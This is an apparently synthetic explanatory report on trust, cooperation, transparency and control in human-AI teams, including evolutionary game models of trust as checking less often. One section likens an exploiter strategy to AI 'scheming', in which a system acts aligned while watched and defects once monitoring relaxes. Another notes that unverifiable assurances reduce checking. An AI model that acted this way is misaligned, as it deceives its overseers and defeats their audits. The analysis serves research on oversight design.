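# How control over AI teammates and explanations of their behaviour affect trust and cooperation over time

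## What directability, transparency and explainability mean in a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that work towards a shared goal. The AI is a teammate rather than just a tool when it does its own part of the task and each side's work depends on the other's. By working with the system repeatedly, people learn how far to trust it, when to check it and when to stop cooperating with it. Three properties of the system may shape this learning: whether people can direct it (directability), whether they can see what it is doing (transparency) and whether it gives its reasons (explainability). Much of this vocabulary comes from earlier research on cockpit automation, industrial controllers and robots, and different groups have used the same words for different things.

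### A search in several rounds

Suppose a firefighter and a small tracked robot search a damaged office building in ten-minute rounds. In each round, the robot drives along a corridor, looks into the rooms and marks each one on a shared map as empty or occupied. The firefighter carries people out and lifts rubble that blocks the robot. Someone may die if the robot marks an occupied room as empty, and the firefighter loses minutes that somebody else needed if it marks an empty room as occupied.

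*Transparency* is how easily a person can see what the AI is doing, what it knows and what it will do next. In the third round, the robot leaves the east corridor half searched and heads for the west stairs. The firefighter can follow this change of plan as it happens if the map shows where the robot is, which rooms it has yet to search and where it will go next. *Explainability* is how far the AI can say why it acted or decided as it did, in terms a person can use. For example, the robot might add that its microphone picked up knocking from the stairs. *Directability* is how far a person can change what the AI does, by command, suggestion, correction, approval or interruption. The firefighter may also be able to send the robot back to finish the corridor, or veto the move before it starts. A robot can be transparent but not directable if it has an excellent map display and no radio receiver,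 or directable but not transparent if it has a stop button and no display.

By the fourth round the firefighter has some experience with the robot. When it marks a room "empty", she can walk past the door or open it and look. *Trust* is her willingness to depend on the robot at some risk. *Reliance* is the act of depending on it, such as using the mark or leaving the corridor to the robot. If the corridor is filling with smoke, she may rely on a robot she does not trust. *Distrust* is the expectation that the robot will fail or harm her interests, which leads her to guard against it (she searches every room again) or to withdraw (she switches it off). On her first day with the robot she may feel neither trust nor distrust. Her trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the robot performs. If its marks are right nine times in ten, she trusts it too much when she treats them as certain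 and too little when she treats them as no better than chance.

*Cooperation* means acting for the joint benefit when one could act alone or selfishly. The firefighter cooperates when she breaks off her own search to lift a beam out of the robot's way, though she may be following orders and not trust the robot at all. The US National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of a report on human-AI teaming, separates cooperation from coordination. Coordination concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, while cooperation occurs when individual goals differ from the joint goal and somebody gives something up. The chapter also describes "strain tests", in which one team member has the chance to help another to its own disadvantage, and says that passing them strengthens trust.

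### From observable machines to coactive design

The demand that machines be both visible and steerable comes fairly clearly from *How to make automated systems team players*, in which Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked designers to build two characteristics into automated agents from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the agents are doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability lets users redirect the machine fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods were responding to the way people usually blame "human error" when a person and a machine perform badly together. They held that many such systems work at all only because resourceful people make up for machines that neither communicate nor cooperate.

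Two years later, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) explained why teams need these properties in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*. They defined *joint activity* as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and named four requirements for it. Participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together (the "Basic Compact"), be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain *common ground*, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The Compact obliges anyone who intends to drop out to signal it. On this account, the robot that silently left the east corridor let its partner down even if the knocking was real, because she went on planning as if somebody were searching those rooms.

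Common ground takes work. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, which did not show who had seen it. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he telephoned him to make sure. Klein and colleagues counted such effort among their ten challenges, because signalling, staying predictable and watching a partner's status all take time and energy. The part that matters most for trust is the *monitoring cost*, the time and effort it takes to find out whether a partner did what it should have done. Game theorists have built models in which trust means checking less often.

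Klein and colleagues also noted that the more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the harder it may become to predict, which may make operators hesitant to adapt to it in turn. They were writing about the automation of 2004, which could hardly negotiate a goal or follow instructions in ordinary language. Agents that can do both are easier to direct, but this problem remains because their flexibility gives their partners more behaviour to anticipate.

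In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned the theory into an engineering method for robots. Their central concept is *interdependence*, the complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint activity. Hard dependencies must be met for the activity to go ahead. For example, if the robot cannot lift rubble, someone else must. Soft dependencies are optional but offer a chance to do better, as when one partner warns another of a loose step or mentions that it is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspected that managing soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

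Relying on a partner also creates new dependencies. A guide dog helps a blind person find the way, but the person then needs to control where the dog leads. Similarly, once the firefighter in the office building leaves the corridor to the robot, she needs to know how far it has got and be able to call it back. If the two were searching separate buildings, she could ignore the robot until the end and then count the results. Interdependence makes directability, transparency and explainability matter because they let each party fit its actions to the other's while the work is still going on.

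Johnson and colleagues named three requirements, observability, predictability and directability, and gave designers a procedure for working out what each involves in a given task. The designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each needs. For every possible division of labour, the designer then grades how well the performer could do the subtask alone, from fully to not at all, and how a partner could help, whether by supplying a missing capacity, making the result more reliable or speeding up the work. A later short paper, *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, explains how to use the resulting table to identify who must observe what, who must predict what and who must be able to direct whom. When a capable but sometimes mistaken robot marks rooms, the firefighter would need to see how sure it is of each mark, know which room comes next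 and be able to order a second look.

Johnson and colleagues insisted that the aim is to provide sufficient support for the relationships the team needs, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They applied the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest among 26 teams from eight countries. Such a contest measures how well operator and robot perform together, but not what happens to the operator's trust.

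### Where the definitions conflict

"Transparency" is the most confusing of the three terms because it has several meanings. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) lists organisational, process, data, algorithmic and decision transparency before turning to what a system's operator needs. It quotes a 2014 definition from Chen and colleagues that covers an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process, and so treats reasons as part of transparency. The committee instead separates "display transparency", which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives information afterwards on the logic or factors behind it.

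How transparency is defined changes what an experiment seems to have found. Mercado and colleagues (2016), whose results the National Academies chapter reports, gave people an agent's recommendations at three levels of "transparency". The second level added the agent's reasoning, and people's correct use of the agent rose by 11%. The third added uncertainty, and correct use rose by only 2% more, while correct rejection of the agent's advice rose by 14%. Anyone who takes transparency to mean seeing the system's state would attribute the 11% gain to the state display, even though it came when the reasoning was added.

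From here on, this report uses "transparency" for information about what the AI is doing, knows or will do next, and "explainability" for information about why. The committee separates the two by time, which gives the same answer in most cases but works poorly for a robot that announces, before it moves, that it is going west because of the knocking. By content, "going west" is transparency and "because of the knocking" is explainability. A confidence figure ("70% sure this room is empty") counts as transparency because it concerns what the system knows. Older terms fit these definitions with little loss. Observability is transparency, and so is predictability when it comes from seeing the AI's plan. A robot that always searches clockwise is predictable without any display, and this report keeps the term "predictability" for that case.

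The same problem can easily be placed in different categories. In a 2007 field study, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen followed scientists who worked remotely with a robot in a desert and were often puzzled about why it had made certain decisions. Johnson and colleagues, describing the study, classified this as a problem of predictability, but under the definitions used here it is a lack of explanation.

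An explanation can meet the definition of explainability without giving the true reason for the AI's behaviour. The National Academies committee also asked for accuracy, with good reason. It cites studies in which explanations risked over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. Johnson and colleagues defined directability as mutual and broad enough to include a mere warning that changes what somebody does. This report narrows the term to a person directing the AI.

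Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the review that later work cites most often for its definition of trust, described trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They also quoted Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who instead defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". Trust here means a willingness to depend at some risk, which is close to the second definition. The phrase about monitoring and control makes it unclear whether the firefighter is trusting the robot if she can watch its camera and stop it at any moment. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, note that a person with perfect knowledge of a partner can act on that knowledge and does not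 need trust. Transparency and directability might therefore increase reliance by making trust less necessary, and an experimenter who records only reliance would mistake this for trust.

Distrust also has two meanings in this literature. Lee and See used it to mean trust that falls short of what the automation can do, which is better called undertrust. Tielman and colleagues use it to mean a refusal to be vulnerable because one believes the other party may not act in one's interest, which is different from merely lacking trust. This report uses the second meaning. Whether distrust is a separate attitude or only the low end of trust is a question for the questionnaire studies.

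### Three ways of measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by asking people, by recording what they leave to the AI and by counting how often they check it.

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. The best known is the 12-item trust in automation scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the competent use of generative AI, McGrath and colleagues validated the scale in 2025 for contemporary AI applications and derived a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was. Scores on the short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which is not the same as actually relying on it.

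Studies differ in which forms of reliance they record. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists compliance (following the system's recommendation), delegation (handing over a task one could do oneself), intervention (taking back control), reliance in a narrow sense (not overriding the system, even when it errs) and response time after an alert.

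None of these alone shows whether the person relied on the AI at the right moments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that this requires knowing whether the advice was correct in each case. In an invented example, the robot marks 100 rooms and gets 80 right, and three firefighters decide which marks to accept. Rejecting a mark means taking the opposite view of the room.

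| Firefighter | Right marks accepted | Wrong marks accepted | Right marks rejected | Wrong marks rejected | Rooms judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects only the wrong marks | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejects one mark in five at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

The last two both accept 80 marks out of 100, so they rely on the AI equally, but one makes no mistakes and the other would have done better to accept every mark. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 empirical studies, out of 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of the 22 tested novices. The field therefore knows more about how much people rely on AI than about how well they judge when to rely on it.

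How often people check a teammate's work is the measure closest to the idea that trust replaces supervision. An experimenter can count how often the firefighter opens a door that the robot has already marked. This count depends on the effort of checking as well as on trust. If the robot streams pictures of each room, she may look at every one because looking takes no effort. The experimenter may not record these glances, so a more transparent system can appear to need less checking when people are only checking it in a different way.

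There is good evidence that trust ratings and behavioural measures of reliance diverge. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had both kinds of measure; "dependence" is their word for reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

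Ranes and colleagues found the same gap between reported trust and actual use among professionals. Seventeen military aviators completed four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise, with automation available for four subtasks and correct either 70% or 90% of the time. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust technology also reported more trust in this system, but neither measure of trust predicted how they used it. The type of subtask predicted what they delegated, and they were more likely to comply with a prompt when their mental workload was higher. Finding no correlation among seventeen people is weak evidence that none exists, but the result agrees with Patton and Wickens's much broader review.

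Lee and See had already explained why such gaps between trust and reliance should appear. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, and that attitude shapes the intention to use it, but the person can act on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts the automation may lack the time to engage it, or may decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. Operators who are confident of doing the job well also have less reason to hand it over. People may also rely on a system they don't trust much. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI little but relied on it heavily, and did the opposite with human experts. They considered the experts more knowledgeable but faced social barriers to consulting them.

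If an experiment raises scores on a trust questionnaire but people check the AI's work as often as before, it may have changed their opinion of the AI without changing how they work with it. A drop in checking without a change in scores may only mean that the experiment made people busier.

### Why each property might change trust over time

There are reasons both to expect and to doubt that each property matters over repeated rounds. Everything that follows is hypothesis.

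Transparency gives a person more evidence per round. A display lets the firefighter see the robot pass a half-open door without looking in, whereas otherwise she would learn of a missed victim only if somebody happened to find one. Her trust should then move towards the robot's actual performance, so it should fall if the robot performs poorly. On this view, transparency makes trust more accurate but doesn't consistently raise or lower it. However, *Trusting AI Teammates* cites research in which failures changed trust more than successes did, so seeing more of the system's ordinary small errors might lower trust below the level its performance justifies.

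Explanations could limit the damage an error does to trust. Lee and See called trust *specific* when it attaches to a particular function of a system rather than the whole. If the robot reports that dust had covered its heat sensor, the firefighter can discount its marks in dusty rooms and keep using the rest. Without that explanation, she may discount them all. The benefit would appear in later rounds. The National Academies committee expected something similar, because people under time pressure cannot absorb an explanation on the spot, so it mostly improves their understanding for the next occasion. A rival hypothesis is that explanations raise trust because they sound competent. Having a good robot and a bad one explain themselves in the same style would separate the two hypotheses, since only the rival one predicts that trust rises equally for both.

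Directability limits the harm an error can do. A firefighter who can call the robot back risks less by letting it try, so she may gain experience with it that she would otherwise have avoided. Corrections can also apply to later behaviour. Klein and colleagues described policies, explicit bounds that people set on an agent's behaviour and can change while it runs, and expected these to make the agent more predictable in whatever they cover. The aviators used the automation for longer when they delegated to it on their own initiative than when they complied with a prompt, but they chose when to delegate, so the difference may reflect an existing preference. People may also rely on an AI only because they can override it, rather than because they trust it, and would then stop relying on it if somebody removed the override. Control can even hinder learning, because if the firefighter corrects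 every doubtful mark at once, she never finds out which of them were right. In 2022 the National Academies committee still listed the effect of directability on trust as a subject for research.

The properties may also work only in combination. Christoffersen and Woods wanted people to redirect a machine when they recognised a need to, and people can't recognise that need without some view of what the machine is doing. A firefighter who has an override but no display has to guess when to use it. If she can see the robot leave the east corridor half searched but has no way to redirect it, she may end the day trusting it less than if she had seen nothing.

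## Game theory of trust as checking less often

Each time the firefighter walks past a marked door without opening it, she saves time but takes a risk. Evolutionary game theorists have worked out when this habit is worthwhile if partners may be reliable, clumsy or ready to exploit her once she stops checking. The players in their models follow fixed rules, so the results cannot show how people behave. Experimenters can still use them to work out what follows if trust consists in checking less, including what to expect when a system becomes easier to check.

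### Why trust must be separate from cooperation

Economists commonly measure trust with the Trust Game. An investor receives some money and decides how much to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. The amount the investor sends is the measure of trust. But sending money is also the cooperative move, so the same payment measures both trust and cooperation. Testing whether trust causes cooperation requires measuring the two separately.

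Orbell (1994) argued that if trust means cooperating in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can never be rational, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Orbell proposed looking instead at whether people choose to play at all. In *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (2005), Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues changed the game so that players could show trust in a partner separately from cooperating with them. Cooperation in their six studies sometimes reached about 95%, higher than in the standard game.

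Han, Perret and Powers (2021), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, separated trust from cooperation by treating trust as reduced monitoring. A player trusts a partner to the extent that she has stopped paying to find out what the partner did, so she can cooperate without trusting by checking every time. An observer can tell the difference without knowing her thoughts, so the measure also works for machines. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, extended the model from the Prisoner's Dilemma to other games and to players who make mistakes; the revised version appeared as *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2026). *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies the measure to language-model agents, using the cost an agent pays to verify its partner.

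Defining trust as checking less often is open to challenge, since people sometimes check partners they trust. *Trust under watch* (Kuzminska, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found, in six experiments with 4,086 people in four countries, that whether trust and monitoring oppose each other depends on the context. For example, a firefighter may trust the robot completely but still check every room again because the rules require it. Counting checks works best as a measure of trust when checking is voluntary and takes time, effort or money.

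### The games and the strategies

In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the "temptation", and the cooperator earns S, the "sucker's payoff". The values of T and S determine which kind of social dilemma the players face. In a social dilemma, individual interest can get in the way of the best joint result. Perret and colleagues studied one example of each of three kinds more closely.

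| Game | T | S | Best move if the partner cooperates | Best move if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | −1 | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 1.25 | 0.25 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 0.1 | −1 | Cooperate | Defect |

In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather the other dug, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. Stag Hunt is more a problem of coordination than of greed, because the hunters can catch the stag only together and each risks turning up alone.

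The players meet repeatedly. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability, so they play r rounds on average. If that probability is 98%, r is 50. Repetition lets a player respond to what the partner did. The classic strategy is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Most models assume that a tit-for-tat player learns her partner's last move at no cost. Han and colleagues instead subtract a monitoring cost, ε, from her payoff each time she checks. Seeing what a partner did is often not enough to tell whether it cooperated. An online shopper can see that a parcel has arrived but not whether the goods are genuine, and the user of a language model can see that a task is finished but not whether the result is what she wanted. A tit-for-tat player incurs ε in every round, while players who always cooperate or always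 defect never incur it, because nothing they learned would change their next move.

Han and colleagues' trusting strategy, TUC, begins as tit-for-tat. A truster checks every round until the cooperative moves she has seen outnumber the defections by a threshold, θ. From then on she cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. People behave somewhat like this when monitoring costs real money. In a repeated trust game with 152 people, Goeschl and Jarke found that charging for monitoring led players to buy less information, mainly in the early rounds, without making them less willing to trust.

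Han and colleagues also built a strategy that exploits trusters (TUD), which cooperates until the threshold θ and then defects for good. The exploiter knows exactly when its partner will start checking less often, because both use the same θ. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trusters, and note that a real exploiter would have to spend resources to find the threshold. Perret and colleagues compare this strategy to "scheming", in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues others once the developers stop watching closely. In this comparison, the monitoring cost represents the cost of an audit.

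### What the players earn

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2 and S = −1, and with r = 50, θ = 3 and ε = 0.25, two tit-for-tat players cooperate and check in every round, so each earns 1 − ε = 0.75 a round.

Two trusters also cooperate throughout, but they check in all of the first 3 rounds and in only a fraction p of the other 47. Each therefore earns, per round,

1 − θε/r − p(r − θ)ε/r.

With p = 0.25 this is 1 − 0.015 − 0.059, or about 0.93. By trusting, each of them has avoided nearly three quarters of the monitoring cost.

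Now suppose an exploiter meets a truster. They cooperate and check for 3 rounds, earning 0.75 in each. The exploiter then defects and collects T in every round up to and including the one in which the truster checks. He is sure of the first such round, gets a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Over the r − θ rounds that remain, these probabilities add up to

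(1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p,

which is the expected number of rounds he gets away with. After that the truster plays tit-for-tat, both defect, and he earns nothing more. His average per round is

[θ(1 − ε) + T(1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p] / r.

If the truster checks a quarter of the time, the exploiter can expect 4 profitable rounds at 2 points each. With the 2.25 points from the opening, he earns 10.25 points over 50 rounds, or 0.205 a round, far less than he would have earned by staying honest. If the truster checks only one round in 25 (p = 0.04), the exploiter can expect 21.3 profitable rounds and earns about 0.90 points a round.

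| Average earnings per round | p = 0.25 | p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat player with tit-for-tat player | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Truster with truster | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| Exploiter with truster | 0.205 | 0.898 |
| Truster with exploiter | −0.250 | −0.510 |

Even at p = 0.04, an exploiter among trusters earns slightly less than the trusters earn from one another. Trusters are still vulnerable because each encounter with an exploiter lowers their payoff so much. In a group of 100 that contains only these two types, exploiters earn more than trusters once there are 11 of them, according to the payoff formulas. When trusters check a quarter of the time, it takes 71. Occasional checks therefore catch individual cheats and also determine how much cheating the group can absorb before cheating becomes the better strategy.

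### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues do not assume that players work any of this out. They assume imitation. In a population of 100, a player A now and then compares her average earnings, f_A, with those of another player B, f_B, and adopts B's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi function:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The probability that A switches to B's strategy is one half when the two earn the same, and it approaches 1 as B earns more relative to A. The parameter β sets how strongly the difference in earnings affects this probability. With β = 0.1, the value used for the main results, the difference matters only slightly. A tit-for-tat player earning 0.75 who meets a truster earning 0.93 switches with a probability of 50.4%.

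Small biases accumulate over many encounters. According to the formulas, the strategy of a single truster among 99 tit-for-tat players has a 2.1% chance of eventually taking over the whole population, compared with 1% for a strategy with no advantage and less than 0.4% for that of a lone tit-for-tat player among 99 trusters. Han and colleagues also let players very occasionally try a strategy that nobody else is using. If this is rare enough, everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time, and the population moves from one strategy to another. The "frequency" of trust in their results is the share of time that the population consists entirely of trusters.

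Trusters do not remain common forever. A player who always cooperates earns a full 1 a round among them, because she never gives up any of her payoff to check, so her strategy can spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects then earns 2 a round from each unconditional cooperator, and cooperation collapses until players who check can re-establish it.

### When trust raises cooperation

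To measure what trust adds, Han et al. and Perret et al. compared a population that could use all five strategies with one limited to tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. They could not have made this comparison with a model that defined trust as cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trusting strategy was the most common at monitoring costs between 0 and about 0.3, though tit-for-tat did just as well when monitoring had no cost. As the cost rose, tit-for-tat quickly became rare while trusters persisted, and at high costs most players always defected. Adding the two trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every cost, despite the exploiters. The increase was largest at moderate and high costs, since tit-for-tat already secured plenty of cooperation when the cost was low.

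Trust can also reduce cooperation. This happened when each check lowered a player's payoff only slightly and trusters hardly ever checked, because exploiters could then make gains that tit-for-tat players would have prevented. Trusters did best when they checked at an intermediate rate. When Han and colleagues multiplied the game's payoffs by 1,000 but left the deduction for each check unchanged, exploiters dominated in games of about 20 rounds, because one successful betrayal outweighed everything the truster could recover later. In longer games, trusters did well over a wider range of stakes.

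Across the three games, Perret and colleagues found that trust raised cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In Stag Hunt without errors, trusters were still common but added almost nothing to the level of cooperation. In this game, a player who always defects earns only 0.1 a round against one who always cooperates, while two who always cooperate earn 1 each. So once unconditional cooperators are established, nobody gains by exploiting them and they have no need to check. Tit-for-tat helps to get cooperation started, but after that its checking lowers the player's payoff without any benefit.

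Perret and colleagues let players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended. When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single slip sets off retaliation, which provokes further retaliation. A truster misses any slip in a round she doesn't check. Suppose a partner means to cooperate in every round but slips in 2% of them. Over the 47 rounds after trust forms, a player who checks every round has a 61% chance of seeing at least one slip, whereas a truster who checks a quarter of the time has a 21% chance.

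With errors included, trust raised cooperation in Stag Hunt too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit was greatest at an error rate of 2–3%. Error rates of up to 10% did not reduce the benefit in any of the three games, although trusters became less common as errors increased. Checking less often (p = 0.04 rather than 0.25) increased cooperation in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an unchecked partner poses a greater risk.

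The game a person plays with an AI teammate depends on whose interests the AI serves. Han and colleagues had in mind a sales chatbot, which may profit its owner by recommending a more expensive product than the customer needs. This is close to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The search robot has nothing to gain from marking an unsearched room "empty", and its failures are mostly accidental, so Stag Hunt with errors seems the better comparison. If so, a firefighter does better in the model when she forgives a certain number of wrong marks by not checking for them. But the benefit depends on the robot's errors being rare and unrelated to one another. The model does not include systematic errors, such as misreading every dusty room.

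A result from human participants seems to conflict with the finding about temptation. *The Complementary Nature of Trust and Contract Enforcement*, a working paper by Bartling, Fehr and colleagues whose final version appeared in 2026, found that trust had no effect on the gains from trade when contracts were weakly enforced, and had larger effects as enforcement improved. Weak enforcement is presumably where cheating tempts people most. But Bartling and colleagues defined trust as a belief that the other party is trustworthy, whereas the benefit that Perret and colleagues calculated comes from a policy of checking at first and less often later. Believing that a partner is trustworthy may not bring the same benefit.

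### What follows for transparency and explanation

Han and colleagues argue that the cost of verifying what a machine did should be low relative to what is at stake, for example by making its activities transparent to the user or to expert auditors. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise treat transparency as a lower monitoring cost. Streaming pictures of each room to the firefighter would lower this cost, ε.

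In this model, transparency can increase cooperation while reducing trust. If ε falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and p stays at 0.25, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.95 a round instead of 0.75, and the advantage of being a truster shrinks from about 0.18 to less than 0.04. Han and colleagues likewise predicted that people will rely on trust more with opaque machines than with each other, because the machines cost more to check. If people check more often after an experimenter gives them a better display, the display has therefore not necessarily failed. It is more informative to measure whether they kept cooperating and how much time the checking took. Perret and colleagues add that lowering the cost of checking should affect cooperation less in coordination problems such as Stag Hunt than where the temptation to defect is strong.

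Han and colleagues count machines' limited ability to explain themselves among the reasons why they are hard to check, but they do not say when an explanation would make checking easier. On a natural reading of the model, it does so only if the explanation is easier to verify than the act itself. Suppose the robot marks a room "empty" and adds that its heat sensor read 19 degrees in all four corners. If the firefighter can call up the readings, she can check the mark in seconds without opening the door. If the robot instead adds that it searched the room carefully, she would have to search the room herself to verify that, so ε does not change. An exploiter can offer the same assurance just as easily. Such assurances might still make people check less, though they supply no new evidence. In the model, this lowers p, and the exploiter gains more from a truster as p falls.

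### What the model leaves out

In this model, a truster who catches a defection never regains trust. She plays tit-for-tat until the game ends, even if the defection was a slip and the partner cooperates in every later round. She may resume cooperating, but she never goes back to checking less often. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that people do rebuild trust, and suggest that allowing for this could increase cooperation in the long run or make more elaborate exploitation possible. An exploiter would first have to cooperate for long enough to earn a second chance. The model also lacks a strategy for settled distrust, in which a player gives up on a partner and rarely checks again, which Bashir and colleagues add.

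The threshold θ and the checking rate are fixed in advance, so no player adjusts either in response to experience, stakes or a display that makes checking easier. Han and colleagues found the same general pattern with θ at 5 and 10 as at 3. The overall amount of checking changes only as some strategies replace others. A real firefighter who gets a better map would probably change her checking habits within the hour, but the model cannot predict by how much. Han and colleagues also assume that a check always reveals the truth, whereas a glance at a camera picture can miss someone lying behind a desk. All the players belong to one population and copy one another. Perret and colleagues propose treating AI agents as a separate group, which might monitor people more easily than people can monitor them.

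The model does not include directability. A player can respond to a defection only by changing her own later moves; she cannot correct her partner, withhold approval or interrupt. Even in the round in which a truster catches the exploiter, she still receives the full sucker's payoff. Suppose she had a veto that cancelled any defection made while she was checking. By the formulas above, the expected number of rounds in which she is exploited would fall from 4 to 3 if she checks a quarter of the time, and from 21.3 to about 20.5 if she checks one round in 25, because the veto saves at most the one round in which she is looking. A standing instruction that the partner had to obey in every round, watched or not, would protect her far more, but modelling it would require explaining why an exploiter would comply.

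## Game theory of distrust between users and AI developers

The company that makes the search robot loses income if fire services stop using it, so it has a reason to build a safe one. Bashir and colleagues modelled this relationship in March 2026, with a population of users and a population of AI developers that each adapt to what the other does. Users in this model trust or distrust the developer, not an AI teammate. They decide whether to adopt a developer's system and how often to check it, but they cannot correct it or ask for its reasons. The model therefore covers transparency, as easier checks, and one crude kind of control, the ability to stop using the system.

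### Five kinds of user, two kinds of developer

A developer is either safe, which means that it complies with safety rules at some extra cost, or unsafe. It keeps the same policy for all ten rounds of its dealings with a user. Users follow one of five strategies:

- A blind adopter uses the system in every round and never checks it.
- An abstainer never uses it.
- A constant checker plays tit-for-tat, so she checks in every round and uses the system again only if the last check found it safe.
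- A truster starts as a constant checker and, much as in the earlier models, relaxes after three safe rounds in a row, from then on checking with a probability of only 0.25. Unlike the earlier trusters, she can come to trust a developer again after a check has found its system unsafe.
- A distruster also starts as a constant checker. After three unsafe rounds in a row she gives up on the system and checks it with a probability of only 0.25. If one of these checks finds it safe, she returns to constant checking and may adopt it again.

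Distrust here is a rule of behaviour, regardless of what the user feels. A user who distrusts a developer stops using its AI but still checks on it occasionally, as a fire service might cancel its robots but still read a test report now and then. Like trust, distrust saves the user the effort of frequently checking a developer she has already made up her mind about.

### What each side earns

In each round of use, the user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one (the benefit of 4 multiplied by a "risk factor" of −0.2). The developer gains 4 whenever somebody uses its system. Safety reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5 every round, whether or not anyone uses the system, and an unsafe developer incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each round of use. Each check reduces the user's payoff by ε.

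All three kinds of user who check will use an unsafe system once, in the first round, and then stop. That one use lowers their payoff by an average of 0.08 a round over ten rounds. The constant checker also loses ε in every round by checking. So does the truster, because she never sees the three safe rounds that would lead her to check less often. The distruster checks in the first three rounds and, on average, in a quarter of the other seven. That makes 4.75 checks in ten rounds, so she loses 0.475ε a round by checking.

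| User | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Constant checker | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Truster | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Distruster | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

Cutting corners earns a developer 0.4 more per round than developing safely when a user adopts blindly, but over 3 less when a user checks. If nobody abstains and a share k of users check, an unsafe developer earns an average of 3.9 − 3.51k per round. Safe development earns more once k exceeds 0.4/3.51, or about 11%, so a small minority of checkers can protect all the other users. Abstainers don't provide this protection because they also deprive safe developers of income. When more than 86% of users abstain, safe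 development is not worthwhile even if everyone else checks.

### Cheap, moderate and expensive checks

In Bashir and colleagues' model, users and developers copy peers who earn more, and all strategies start out equally common. When the cost of checking, ε, was small (they give no exact value), nearly all developers soon became safe and distrusters became the most common users. At ε = 0.5, both populations cycled. Blind adopters were often the largest group of users, developers then became unsafe, more vigilant users (mostly distrusters) took over, and developers became safe again. At ε = 1, blind adopters led at first, but abstainers then replaced them and safe development collapsed.

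The payoff table goes a long way towards explaining this. Which strategy earns a user the most depends on how many developers are unsafe:

| Cost of a check | Adopting blindly is best | Trusting is best | Distrusting is best | Abstaining is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | below 7% unsafe | 7–50% | 50–97% | above 97% |
| ε = 0.5 | below 51% | never | 51–92% | above 92% |
| ε = 1 | below 80% | never | 80–84% | above 84% |

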